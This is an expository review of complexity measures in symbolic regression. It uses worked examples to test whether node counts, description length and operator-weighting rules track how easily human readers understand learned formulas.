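# Does a shorter formula make a model easier to understand? Measures of equation complexity and the evidence from human readers

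## Equations learned from data, and what it means to understand one

Symbolic regression is a branch of machine learning that searches for a mathematical formula to fit a dataset. Ordinary regression starts from a form that the analyst has chosen, such as a straight line, and finds only the numbers in it. Symbolic regression searches for the form too, and may combine variables, constants, arithmetic and functions such as cosine or logarithm in any arrangement. The result is an equation that fits on a line or two, whereas nobody can follow the workings of a black-box model, such as a large neural network, by looking at them. Physics is one of the main applications, and *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (Aldeia, 2025) describes the goal there as "automating Kepler", after the astronomer who derived his laws of planetary motion from tables of observations.

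Most of these methods favor short formulas over long ones, partly because short formulas are supposed to be easier to understand. Researchers have usually assumed this instead of testing it with readers.

### From a table of data to a list of formulas

The documentation of PySR, an open-source program for symbolic regression, contains a small example. The data are a table of 100 rows. Five columns, x₀ to x₄, hold random numbers, and a further column, y, holds values computed from two of them by the rule y = 2.5382 cos(x₃) + x₀² − 0.5. The program receives the numbers but not the rule. It may use addition, multiplication, sine, cosine, the exponential and the reciprocal, and it returns six formulas (constants rounded here):

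| Formula | Complexity | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.43 | 1 | 42.35 | 0 |
| x₀ × x₀ | 3 | 3.44 | 0.919 |
| x₀ × x₀ − 0.28 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.921 |
| x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) | 6 | 1.37 | 0.968 |
| x₀ × x₀ + 2.46 × cos(x₃) | 8 | 0.25 | 0.994 |
| x₀ × x₀ + 2.538 × (cos(x₃) − 0.197) | 10 | 0.00 | 1.000 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a model accounts for. The values here are calculated from the errors. The constant 4.43 ignores every input, so its error is the whole variation, and a formula's R² is the fraction of that error it removes. A formula with three symbols already accounts for 92 per cent of the variation. The last formula is the original rule rearranged, since 2.538 times 0.197 is 0.5, but a reader has to multiply the two numbers to see the 0.5.

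A list like this is a Pareto front, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats. One formula beats, or "dominates", another if it is at least as good on both accuracy and complexity and better on at least one. A seven-symbol formula with an error of 2 would not make the list, because x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) is both shorter and more accurate. The front does not determine which formula to use. PySR marks one by a rule that the user can change, and the user may pick a different formula.

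Measured data are seldom so obliging. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar (2024), in *Shape Arithmetic Expressions*, ran PySR on the stress-strain curve of aluminium at 300 °C, a record of the stress in the metal as a machine stretches it. The formula 63.3e^(−x), which they count as size 4, reached an R² of only 0.163. At size 6, 74.9 cos(7.78x) reached 0.733. A close fit, with an R² of 0.970, took a formula of size 18:

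y = 168 cos((7.23 − cos(e^(−421x)))(x − 2.03)) − 88.1

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar judge the longer formulas in their list much less comprehensible than the short ones. Few readers will disagree, but this is the two authors' opinion rather than a measured result.

### Formulas as trees, and how a program searches them

A computer usually stores a formula as an expression tree. In the tree for x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃), the plus sign is at the top, with a multiplication sign and a cosine below it. The multiplication sign has two copies of x₀ below it, and the cosine has x₃. Operators and functions are internal nodes, which have branches below them, and variables and constants are leaves, which have none. The program calculates the formula's value from the leaves upwards. If x₀ = 3 and x₃ = 0, the multiplication gives 9, the cosine gives 1 and the plus sign gives 10. The tree has six nodes, so the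 formula's complexity in the table is 6. Its depth, the number of steps from the top to the furthest leaf, is 2.

Any function can be written as more than one tree. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (Kahlmeyer, Giesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of x⁴ + x³, which takes five operators if squaring is the only power available. Written as x²(x² + x), it takes four. So the number of nodes depends on how the function is written, and can change while the predictions stay the same.

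Most symbolic regression programs search by genetic programming, which the computer scientist John Koza popularised in the early 1990s. The program starts with a population of random trees and scores each against the data. It then chooses parents, often by drawing small groups at random and keeping the best tree in each. It creates new trees by recombination, which swaps a branch of one parent for a branch of the other, and by mutation, which makes a small random change to a single tree. The better trees survive into the next round, and the cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that this procedure relies on the assumption that trees which already predict well contain pieces of the right answer. The number of candidates is large, and even PySR's toy example involves hundreds of thousands of mutations and evaluations.

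### Why anyone wants a formula

Many systems need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of sorting letters by postal code, a problem people have studied well enough to trust the output. They argue that explanation is needed when nobody can fully specify what the model should achieve. A score on test data then misses some of the goals, so a person has to examine how the model works.

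A reader can check a model for errors. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, retells the case of a model (not a symbolic regression formula) that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that produced the pattern. Measuring accuracy on past data could not expose this fault, because the pattern held in those data.

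People also want to calculate with a formula and to reason from it. Aldeia cites a scoring equation, derived from electronic health records, that predicts which patients have hypertension that resists treatment. In materials science, *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* (2025) gives extrapolation as an advantage over black-box models, because a formula that captures the underlying law should hold beyond the range of the data. That advantage depends on whether the formula does capture the law, and checking this again takes a reader. People also want to learn something from the formula. *VERaiPHY* (2026), a review of machine learning in physics, notes that understanding the learned relation may matter as much in the physical sciences as predicting well.

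### What "understand" can mean

These purposes require different abilities from the reader, but people use "interpretable" for all of them. Lipton argues that anyone making a claim about interpretability should first define the term, and two of his definitions recur throughout the research on formulas.

In Lipton's account, a model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. He concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude. The formula x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) is easy to work out when x₃ is 0 but needs a calculator when x₃ is 1.3, so whether it is simulatable depends partly on whether the person has one.

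Lipton points out that, under this definition, no type of model is simulatable merely by being of that type. A huge linear model or a very deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Being a formula doesn't guarantee simulatability either, since, as Kacprzyk and van der Schaar note, a fully connected neural network with sigmoid activations (a standard S-shaped function) is technically a closed-form expression. Size therefore has to matter too. It affects formulas more directly than decision trees, because a reader of a tree can follow one path from root to leaf and ignore the rest, while every symbol in an ordinary formula is used in every calculation.

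Decomposability is the property that each part of the model has a meaning of its own. Kahlmeyer and colleagues illustrate it with a damped pendulum, one whose swings die away. They fit the same data with two models:

- e^(−x) cos(6x)
- a sum of five cosines, cos(4x) to cos(8x), multiplied in that order by 0.06, 0.13, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.08

The upper formula is a decay multiplied by an oscillation, which describes the motion of a damped pendulum. The five cosines in the lower formula don't correspond to anything in particular. This example illustrates meaning well but is a poor test of length, because the meaningful formula is also much shorter.

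The aluminium formula is harder to interpret, but one can still work out what part of it does. As the strain x goes from 0 to 0.01, the term e^(−421x), nested inside two cosines, falls from 1 to about 0.015, and the value of the whole formula climbs from nearly 0 to about 80. The term thus produces the steep first segment of the curve, where the metal still behaves elastically. Seeing this takes some arithmetic and a knowledge of what such curves look like. Lipton also cautions about reading meanings off parts of a model. In a linear model, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

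A reader may instead want to foresee how the output changes when an input does. In x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃), doubling x₀ quadruples the first term, while changing x₃ can never move the result by more than 2. A reader who knows how squares and cosines behave can see this without exact calculation. The same kind of knowledge reveals an error in the five-cosine model of the pendulum. A sum of cosines with whole-number frequencies repeats every 2π, so at x = 2π the model returns to its starting value of 0.80, when the real pendulum has almost stopped. Kahlmeyer and colleagues describe both pendulum models as predicting well outside the training data, but a reader who knows that cosines repeat can find this error without collecting new data.

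Judging whether a formula is plausible is a separate ability, because it requires knowledge of the subject. A doctor would question the asthma result, while a programmer with no medical training might compute every prediction correctly and notice nothing wrong. Conversely, a physicist may recognise e^(−x) cos(6x) at a glance as a damped oscillation without being able to say what it equals at x = 0.4.

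### How a study can measure understanding

Asking people to rate how understandable a formula seems is the easiest method, but it records only an impression, and a reader can find a formula clear and still misread it. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, warn against relying on such ratings, and on simplified stand-in tasks, when evaluating explainable AI systems.

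Researchers can score recall more objectively. Participants look at a formula, the researcher takes it away, and they write down what they remember. But people can remember symbols without understanding what they do. Many adults, for example, can recite the quadratic formula with no idea why it works. Recall is also unnecessary for someone who can read the equation from a page.

Quiz questions are closer than ratings to how people use a model. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two kinds. In forward simulation, people receive an input and must give the model's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and an output and must say what would have to change to produce a different output. Answers are right or wrong, which is a great advantage over ratings. But a quiz made up only of substitutions tests simulatability, not whether people saw meaning in the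 formula's parts. Partly for this reason, one survey of 334 people asked more than one kind of question about formulas.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also list forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. When specialists choose between formulas this way, the test can capture plausibility, which a substitution quiz cannot. However, it only ranks the formulas, so the preferred one may still be incomprehensible. Researchers also don't learn the reasons for a choice unless they ask, and an expert may simply favour the form used in the field's textbooks.

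All of these are simplified tasks. The most direct test would have the people who need the formula use it in their actual work, and check whether they find more errors or new facts. Doshi-Velez and Kim regard this as strong evidence of success but acknowledge that it takes considerable resources, which is why researchers often run smaller tests instead.

### Complexity as a stand-in

When a search goes through hundreds of thousands of candidate formulas, people cannot judge how easy each one is to understand. The search instead uses a proxy, an easily computed quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. In symbolic regression, the usual proxy is the size of the formula or some other measure of its complexity. Aldeia reports that model size is "often used as a proxy for interpretability", and that authors use "size", "complexity" and "simplicity" interchangeably while calculating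 them in different ways.

Recent papers take it for granted that shorter formulas are easier to understand. *Symbolic regression for defect interactions in 2D materials* says that the search for a formula often requires it to be as concise as possible "to ensure interpretability". *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable models, says that symbolic regression "targets simulatability" by looking for parsimonious expressions. Kacprzyk and van der Schaar accept that larger formulas are often harder to understand, but object that limits on size are not based on any account of how a reader analyses a formula.

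Some good reasons to keep formulas short have nothing to do with readers. Trees in genetic programming tend to grow without predicting any better, and small expressions are easier to search exhaustively. A preference for short formulas can therefore be useful in the software whether or not it helps people understand the result, and its usefulness there is not evidence that it does.

Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies, but consider evaluation without human subjects most appropriate once experiments on people have validated the kind of model or the measure. *Readability Metric* followed this order for algebra. It first collected data on which expressions people find hard to understand, then built a measure that correlates highly with those data and used it to simplify expressions. However, matching the data used to build a measure is easier than predicting what new readers will find hard. Research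 on symbolic regression, by contrast, has mostly computed complexity without measuring understanding. A complexity score can replace a test of understanding only if the formula with the lower score is easier for the people who will read it, in whichever sense of "easier" their purpose requires.

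## The view that fewer symbols make a formula easier

The simplest way to score a formula's difficulty is to count its symbols. Anyone who calculates an output by hand has to perform every operation and remember the intermediate results, so a formula with more operations takes longer and gives more chances for mistakes. Even a reader who only wants the general idea has to look at each symbol once.

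The argument is strongest when one formula contains the other. In PySR's toy example, x₀ × x₀ + cos(x₃) contains all of x₀ × x₀, so its reader must understand everything in the shorter formula and also the added cosine term. Searches often produce lists of formulas that contain one another, because adding a term is one way to improve a formula. The argument is also convincing when the lengths differ greatly, since a formula with six symbols is easier to understand than one with six hundred, almost regardless of what the symbols are.

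Counting has practical advantages too. It requires no judgement about whether a logarithm is harder than a square root, so a biologist and an engineer who count the same tree get the same number. It is also fast enough for large searches. SRBench, the symbolic regression benchmark that William La Cava and colleagues presented in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021), allowed each search between 500,000 and a million evaluations. Counting the symbols in that many formulas adds very little time.

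Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, adds an argument from the history of science: scientists often choose an equation that balances accuracy with simplicity over the most accurate one. Kepler's third law and Planck's law of radiation both began as short formulas fitted to data, and both led to new theory. These cases suggest that short equations can be fruitful, but they are little help in deciding whether a formula with nine symbols is harder to understand than one with seven, which is the kind of comparison a search has to make.

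### Five measures of size

Two small formulas show how the common measures work:

- A = sin(sin(x))
- B = 2x + 3y + z

The tree for A is a chain, with a sine at the top, another sine below it and x at the bottom. The tree for B has a plus sign at the top, which joins 2x + 3y to z. A second plus sign joins 2x to 3y, and each product is a multiplication sign with a number and a variable below it.

| Measure | What it counts | A | B |
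|---|---|---|---|
| Node count | All operators, functions, variables and constants | 3 | 9 |
| Depth | Steps from the top of the tree to the furthest leaf | 2 | 3 |
| Operator count | Operators and functions only | 2 | 4 |
| Distinct variables | Different variables, each once | 1 | 3 |
| Subtree sum | The sizes of all branches, added together | 6 | 27 |

The subtree sum, also known as visitation length or expressional complexity, adds up the number of nodes in every branch of a formula's tree. Every node is the top of a branch, even if the branch is a single leaf. In A, the branches have 3, 2 and 1 nodes, which makes 6. In B, the whole tree has 9 nodes, the branch for 2x + 3y has 7, the two products have 3 each and the five leaves have 1 each, which makes 27. A node deep in the tree belongs to more branches than a node near the top, so it adds more to the total. The subtree sum therefore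 reflects nesting as well as length.

A scores lower than B on all five measures. Yet anyone who can multiply can work out that B equals 11 for x = 1, y = 2 and z = 3, while most people need a calculator to find that A is about 0.746 at x = 1. Because this pair was chosen as a counterexample, it can't show how often counting misleads, but it does show why counting can mislead. Wrapping a formula in a sine adds only one node because a sine takes one input, while adding a constant adds two, the plus sign and the constant. By node count, sin(2x + 3y + z) is therefore simpler than 2x + 3y + z + 1.

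The subtree sum gives the same order, 37 against 39. It penalises long chains of functions, but so slowly that a chain needs six nested sines, with a sum of 28, to score higher than B. A measure that gives a sine more weight than a plus sign avoids the problem, but then somebody has to choose the weights.

### How tools and benchmarks count

By default, PySR measures a formula's complexity by counting the nodes in its expression tree, whatever they contain. Users can change this, and Cranmer, who wrote the program, does not think all nodes are equally easy to understand. He argues that the best definition of a simple formula is the one the user finds most interpretable. His example is the dilogarithm, which looks commonplace to a particle physicist and very strange to a specialist in fluids.

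Applied studies often still count every node equally. *A Machine-Learned Symbolic Committor for a Chemical Reaction* limits a PySR search to a complexity of 20 and a depth of 7, and leaves the other settings at their defaults. *Predicting flexural strength of hybrid FRP-steel reinforced beams using symbolic regression* sets a limit of 30 nodes and counts operators, constants and variables the same. The engineers also banned powers of powers as overly complex, evidently because the node limit alone would have allowed some short expressions that they thought were too hard.

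The count can also determine which formula a user ends up with. *Angular Coefficients from Interpretable Machine Learning with Symbolic Regression* (2025) explains PySR's "score", one of the program's rules for choosing from the list. It is the fall in the logarithm of the error per unit of added complexity. In the toy example, the step from a constant to x₀ × x₀ adds two nodes and cuts the error from 42.35 to 3.44, for a score of about 1.26. The next step, subtracting 0.28, also adds two nodes but hardly changes the error, and scores about 0.01. If a user made each multiplication count as four, the first step would add five units instead of two, and its score would fall to 0.50.

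The SRBench benchmark has used node counts from the start. La Cava and colleagues compared 14 symbolic regression methods with 7 other machine-learning methods on 252 problems, and counted the operators, input variables and constants in each formula. They acknowledged that size is only a proxy for interpretability. Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025), in *Call for Action*, revised the benchmark to cover 25 methods, with 30 runs on each of 24 datasets, and kept the node count. But they gave size a secondary role, tuning the methods on R² alone and basing the overall comparison on R², with the sizes shown alongside. *ERBench* (2026) also describes the revision as focused on ranking by predictive accuracy.

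Half of the 24 datasets come from physics and astronomy, and most of these have an established law for comparison. In almost every such case, the methods found only formulas that were more accurate but longer than the established equation, or shorter but less accurate. This fits Cranmer's point that scientists keep equations that are compact for their accuracy.

Papers from 2026 still treat shorter formulas as more readable without arguing for the connection. In *MOT-SR*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use large language models to propose formulas and count the nodes in each formula's program code "to promote interpretability". In *GenSR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe that understanding an equation matters as much as accurate prediction in science and engineering. They conclude that a method should balance accuracy and computing time with "expression simplicity", and they score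 each candidate as R² minus a multiple of its complexity. *GESR* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes "expression interpretability" among its benchmark results.

*Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception. It describes interpretability as "inherently user-dependent" and lets users choose which operators a formula may contain. But PySR then searches for formulas within that set, again trading error against complexity.

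### One function, several counts

The count can change while the function stays the same, as with x⁴ + x³ and x²(x² + x). Li, Hu and colleagues mention another such pair, cos²x and 1 − sin²x. With a power operator available, cos²x has four nodes and 1 − sin²x has six.

One remedy is to simplify every formula before counting, usually with SymPy, a free algebra program. Researchers disagree about whether this helps. La Cava and colleagues counted both before and after simplification. Kahlmeyer and colleagues counted only afterwards, because SRBench's original software let each method report its own complexity figure, so the results could not be compared. Aldeia and colleagues dropped simplification in the 2025 revision, except for trivial steps such as merging constants. They found SymPy unreliable and warned that it can make a formula longer. For example, SymPy automatically turns 2(x + y),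 which has five nodes, into 2x + 2y, which has seven.

Translation into SymPy can change the count even when the formula looks the same on the page. SymPy has no subtraction, so it stores x − y as x plus −1 times y, with five nodes instead of three. It stores division as multiplication by a power of −1. One formula in the revised benchmark, for data on Newton's law of gravitation, is

0.34 × m₁ / (0.83 × m₂ − 0.09 / m₁) + 1.13

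This formula has 13 nodes if division counts as an ordinary operator. Aldeia and colleagues report a size of 16, the count that results from the way SymPy stores division. For sums, SymPy gives a lower count because it puts all the terms under a single plus sign. B therefore has eight nodes instead of nine and a depth of 2 instead of 3, the same depth as A.

Measures based on program code also depend on arbitrary coding choices. Programmers usually write A in Python as np.sin(np.sin(x)), where "np" is the name of a library. Counting every node that Python's parser creates gives 12 for A and 16 for B, so B is only a third larger than A instead of three times as large. If the programmer imports the sine function directly and writes sin(sin(x)), the count for A drops to 8. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that code length may penalise function calls too heavily. They keep the measure because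 it takes little computation, and they discuss separately how consistently it ranks formulas.

A formula's size also depends on the choice of variables. For Leavitt's law, which relates the brightness of certain pulsating stars to their period P, the benchmark lists the formula −0.94 × log P with a size of 3. That is right only if log P counts as one variable. If the input is P itself, the formula has four nodes.

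Kahlmeyer, Fischer and Giesen (2025), in *Dimension Reduction for Symbolic Regression*, use this effect deliberately. Their example is Washburn's formula for how far a liquid creeps into a narrow pore, √(γrt cos φ / 2η), which they count as 13 nodes (12 later in the article). The pore's radius r and the contact angle φ occur only together, as r cos φ, and replacing this product with a single new variable saves three nodes. One search program could find the formula after the replacement but not before. The replacement helps a reader less than it helps the program, because somebody still has to explain what the new variable stands for.

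A change of units can alter a formula's node count without changing the relationship between the quantities. Aldeia and colleagues standardise their data before each search by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its spread. For Edwin Hubble's measurements of galaxies, a search then returned 0.090 + D, which has three nodes. In the original units, the same line also needs a slope, so the formula becomes a + bD, which has five nodes.

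Changing units can even reverse the order of A and B. If someone records x in units half as large and y in units a third as large, the recorded numbers double and triple, and B becomes x + y + z. If the x in A is an angle recorded in degrees instead of radians, A becomes sin(sin(0.01745x)). Both formulas now have five nodes, but B has the lower depth (2 versus 3) and the lower subtree sum (11 versus 14).

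Most of these effects change the count by a few nodes. They don't matter when one formula has ten symbols and the other has hundreds, but they matter more for neighbours on a Pareto front, which often differ by only one or two nodes. A benchmark can treat all methods alike by applying one convention to every formula, though this doesn't show which count best matches the reader's experience. For example, someone who reads x − y sees three symbols, however SymPy stores the expression.

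### Two reasons to want a short formula

People may prefer a short formula because they expect it to predict new data better or to be easier to read. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated these ideas in a 1999 article on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simpler explanation. He accepted simplicity as a goal in its own right but disputed the common belief that, when two models have the same error on the training data, the simpler one is likely to be more accurate on new data.

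A long formula can predict new data less well because it has enough freedom to fit the random errors in the measurements along with the real pattern, which is called overfitting. For example, Aldeia and colleagues think that a longer formula with a higher R² on the Hubble data is often fitting noise. A penalty on length also limits "bloat", the needless growth of trees in genetic programming.

Authors often justify the same penalty in different ways. *Introduction to using symbolic regression for interpretable machine learning in healthcare* describes balancing the number of terms or operators against the error as a way to ensure both interpretability and accuracy. *Auditable unit-aware thresholds in symbolic regression via logistic-gated operators* presents size penalties as a way to reduce overfitting. Wang and colleagues give both reasons in one paper. They blame overfitting partly on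 methods that ignore complexity, and they introduce their own complexity measure as an aid to interpretability.

Some uses of complexity have nothing to do with either reason. The traditional penalty adds a fixed amount to a formula's error for each unit of complexity. PySR instead multiplies the error by a factor that rises with the number of formulas of the same complexity that the search has recently produced, so it penalizes even short formulas when there are too many of them. Cranmer designed this rule to keep the search exploring all lengths and not settling too early on one form.

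### Description length

Description length is a measure of complexity designed for the first reason, prediction. Suppose one person has to send a dataset to another in as short a message as possible. The sender can transmit a formula, followed by the deviations of the data from it. A longer formula takes up more of the message but may leave smaller deviations. The minimum description length principle is to choose the formula that makes the whole message shortest.

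Kronberger, de França and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Multi-Objective Genetic Programming with Description Length Improves Symbolic Regression Solutions*, use this version:

DL = −log L + k log n + Σ log cᵢ + ½ Σ max(0, log Sᵢᵢ − log 3 + log |θᵢ|)

The first term is the message length needed to encode the deviations. L is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the formula, so a poor fit makes this term large. The next two terms are the length needed to encode the formula's structure. Here k is the number of nodes, leaving out constants and fitted numbers, and n is the number of different symbols among them. Picking one symbol out of n adds log n to the length, and the sender does this k times. The cᵢ are fixed whole numbers in the formula.

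The last term measures how much information is needed to send the fitted numbers θᵢ, after a change of coordinates that makes them roughly independent. Sᵢᵢ measures how quickly the fit deteriorates when θᵢ changes. The faster it deteriorates, the more digits of θᵢ have to be sent.

The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Kronberger and colleagues give the example m × v × v / 2, which has six nodes apart from the constant and four different symbols. Its structure takes 6 log 4 + log 2, or 9.0 nats, to encode. By the same rule, A takes 3 log 2, or 2.1 nats. B takes 7 log 5 + log 2 + log 3, or 13.1 nats, if its 2 and 3 are fixed constants. A is therefore simpler on this measure too.

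Other results of the formula make sense as measures of message length but not of reading difficulty. The structure of sin(cos(x)) takes 3.3 nats to describe, compared with 2.1 for sin(sin(x)), because it contains a third kind of symbol. It is hard to see why a cosine inside a sine should be about 50% harder to read than a sine inside a sine. The fitted numbers also tend to take more nats to describe as the number of observations rises, because more data determine them more exactly. The description of a formula can therefore get longer while the formula on the page stays the same.

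Kronberger and colleagues tested description length as a criterion for selecting formulas on 34 problem settings, with 100 runs each. A genetic programming search first produced a Pareto front of error against program length. They then selected one formula from the front by description length and one by each of several other criteria. They judged the selected formulas by their errors on new data and by their length, and did not involve readers.

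Description length was compared with AIC and BIC, among other criteria. These two standard criteria penalize a model only for its fitted numbers. Formula A has none, so neither criterion penalizes its nested sines. Kronberger and colleagues estimate an 88.8 per cent probability that the formula chosen by description length predicts better than the one chosen by AIC, and a 73.0 per cent probability that it predicts better than the one chosen by BIC. Description length also chose much shorter formulas. When they added its structural penalty, k log n + Σ log cᵢ, to BIC, the probability fell to 51.8 per cent, which is almost no advantage. Most of the benefit over BIC thus seems to come from penalizing symbols, which is good evidence for counting them when the aim is prediction.

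The benefit depends on how much data there is. On one synthetic problem, whose true formula has 24 symbols, selecting a formula by description length gave a median R² of 0.80 on new data after training on 50 observations. Selecting by BIC gave −1.63, far worse than always predicting the average. With 1,000 observations, both exceeded 0.99. More data can therefore remove the statistical reason for avoiding a long formula without making the formula easier to read.

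One exception was data from a chemical distillation tower, on which AIC did best, with an R² of 0.958 against 0.935 for description length. Kronberger and colleagues suspect that this is because the rows came from a time series that was shuffled before being split into training and test data. They also cite tests from the same year by Ramlan and colleagues, in which the performance of such criteria varied between datasets and none was clearly best.

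Description length did poorly as the only goal of a search. The population soon filled with formulas too short to fit the data, and the search stopped improving. Kronberger and colleagues also tried searches with accuracy as one goal and, in place of program length, the part of the description length that covers structure and fitted numbers as the other. The resulting formulas had shorter descriptions but predicted no better, and the calculation took longer. They recommend keeping program length as the second goal during the search, then choosing from the final list by description length or an equivalent that is faster to compute.

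## The view that operators and nesting matter more than length

A count of symbols gives a sine and a plus sign the same weight, and many researchers think this is a mistake. Kommenda, Beham and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity Measures for Multi-Objective Symbolic Regression*, compare e^(sin √x) with 7x² + 3x + 5. They count four nodes in the exponential formula and nine in the quadratic, yet they consider the quadratic less complex and easier to interpret. Anyone who remembers school algebra knows that the quadratic's graph is a parabola. To sketch e^(sin √x), a reader has to work through the square root, then the sine, then the exponential.

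On this view, a formula's difficulty depends on which operators it contains and what they are applied to. The example rests on the intuition of Kommenda and colleagues, who did not test it on readers. Researchers who share this intuition have used it to build very different measures.

### Scores for operators

One measure counts only the non-arithmetic operators, such as sines, roots and powers. Formula A, sin(sin(x)), has two of them, and formula B, 2x + 3y + z, has none. A stricter count includes only non-arithmetic operators applied directly to one another, like the two sines in A. *A Comparison of Structural Complexity Metrics for Explainable Genetic Programming* (Brotto Rebuli, Giacobini and colleagues, 2023) includes both counts among eight measures tried out in searches. Neither count requires choosing weights, but both ignore arithmetic, so a sum of 200 variables scores zero, just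 as B does.

Other measures give each operator a score. Brotto Rebuli and colleagues describe a system, proposed by William La Cava and colleagues in 2016, that scores each operator from 1 to 4 according to its mathematical complexity and adds up the scores. If a sine scored 4 and each arithmetic operator 1, A would score 8 and B would score 4. De Santis and colleagues report a plain node count and a similar weighted count, in which every variable and constant counts as one and only the operators have different weights.

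La Cava and colleagues later introduced a rule that takes account of nesting as well. To score a node, it adds up the scores of the branches directly below and multiplies the total by the node's own weight:

C(n) = cₙ × (sum of C over the branches below n)

Aldeia describes the weight cₙ as an arbitrary positive number that represents how hard the operator's behaviour is for people to understand. He lists the weights in Brush, a symbolic regression program to which he contributes. They include:

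| Weight | Symbols |
|---|---|
| 2 | Constants |
| 3 | Variables, addition, subtraction |
| 4 | Multiplication, squaring |
| 5 | Division, powers, square roots, exponentials, logarithms |
| 6 | Sine, cosine, tangent |
| 9 | log(1 + x), as a single operator |

If a leaf scores its own weight, the x in A scores 3, the inner sine 18 and the whole formula 108. In B, 2x scores 4 × (2 + 3) = 20, and so does 3y. Their sum scores 3 × 40 = 120, and adding z gives 3 × (120 + 3) = 369. B scores more than three times as high as A because each plus sign triples the score of everything below it, even though the rule is meant to discourage complicated operators.

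Aldeia recognises that the rule penalises long sums and suggests letting one plus sign join several terms. B then scores 129, still more than A. Simply adding up the weights gives 15 for A and 27 for B. The scores also depend on which operators the program offers. For example, log(1 + x) scores 27 as a single operator and 75 when built from a logarithm and a plus sign.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Simple Symbolic Inventory Policies*, look for short formulas that tell a manager how much stock to order. They measure simplicity by the number of fitted parameters and by a score for the formula's structure. Before calculating the structural score, they write out every reusable subexpression in full, so that abbreviations cannot make a formula look simpler than it is. They allow formulas to use addition, multiplication, minimum, maximum and a few other elementary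 operations, but not a forecast of future stock.

A structural score might add the number of nodes, the depth, twice the number of parameters and 1.5 times the number of nonlinear operators. If the 2 and 3 in B count as parameters, A scores 8 and B scores 16. The extra weight on the sines is again too small to outweigh B's length. A measure would have to penalise nested functions much more heavily to rank B as the easier formula.

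### Kommenda's rule

Kommenda and colleagues do this with exponents. Their rule starts at the leaves and works up the tree:

| Part of the formula | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
| Variable | 2 |
| Sum or difference | The complexities of the parts, added |
| Product or quotient | The complexities of the parts, multiplied, "+ 1" |
| Square | The complexity of the part, squared |
| Square root | The complexity of the part, cubed |
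| sin, cos, tan, exp, log | 2 to the power of the part's complexity |

Two of the printed rules do not match the worked examples. Kommenda and colleagues give 7x² + 3x + 5 a complexity of 17, which requires adding 1 to the complexity of each factor before multiplying. Then 7x² has (1 + 1) × (4 + 1) = 10, 3x has 6 and the constant 5 has 1. Adding 1 after the multiplication gives a total of 9. They also give e^(sin √x) a complexity of 65,536, which requires the square root rule to square the complexity of x instead of cubing it. The values then go from 2 for x to 4, 16 and 65,536. Cubing gives 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

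The version that reproduces both examples gives A a complexity of 16, because the inner sine has 2² = 4 and the outer one 2⁴ = 16. In B, the two products have 6 each and z has 2, which makes 14. B is therefore simpler than A, as most readers would expect. The rule also corrects a strange result of node counting, by which wrapping a formula in a sine costs less than adding a constant:

| Formula | Nodes | La Cava's rule, Brush weights | Kommenda's rule |
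|---|---|---|---|
| sin(sin(x)) | 3 | 108 | 16 |
| sin(sin(sin(x))) | 4 | 648 | 65,536 |
| 2x + 3y + z | 9 | 369 | 14 |
| 2x + 3y + z + 1 | 11 | 1,113 | 15 |
| sin(2x + 3y + z) | 10 | 2,214 | 16,384 |

But B's complexity is only slightly lower than A's. Adding one variable to B raises its complexity to 16, the same as A's, and adding a second makes it the more complex formula, although 2x + 3y + z + v + w is barely harder to read than B. Adding a third sine to A multiplies its complexity by 4,096.

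### Are the weights arbitrary?

Kacprzyk and van der Schaar object that the exact rules "seem arbitrary". They see no reason why a sine or a logarithm should raise complexity so differently from a square or a square root. They also dispute the motivating example, in which e^(sin √x) scores 65,536 and 7x² + 3x + 5 scores 17, a ratio of about 3,855. They say it is unclear what assumptions would make such a result intuitive. The result is even stranger for the size-18 formula that PySR found for the aluminium curve, which has an exponential inside two cosines. Its complexity is a number with about 22 quintillion digits.

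Defenders can reply that the ratio doesn't matter, because whether one formula dominates another depends only on the order of their scores. The Pareto front would contain the same formulas if e^(sin √x) scored 18 instead of 65,536, as long as the order of the scores stayed the same. This answers most of the complaint about the factor of 4,000, but not all of it. NSGA-II, the search algorithm that Kommenda and colleagues use, also favours formulas that lie far from their neighbours on the front, and those distances depend on the size of the scores.

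The ranking can also depend on an arbitrary choice about how a program stores −x, as the two models of the damped pendulum show. Kommenda's rule gives the sum of five cosines a complexity of 650. It gives the damped oscillation e^(−x) cos(6x) a complexity of 4,225 if the program stores −x as −1 times x, but 325 if the program has a minus operator that takes a single input. Node counting ranks the damped oscillation as simpler in both cases, with 8 or 9 nodes against 34.

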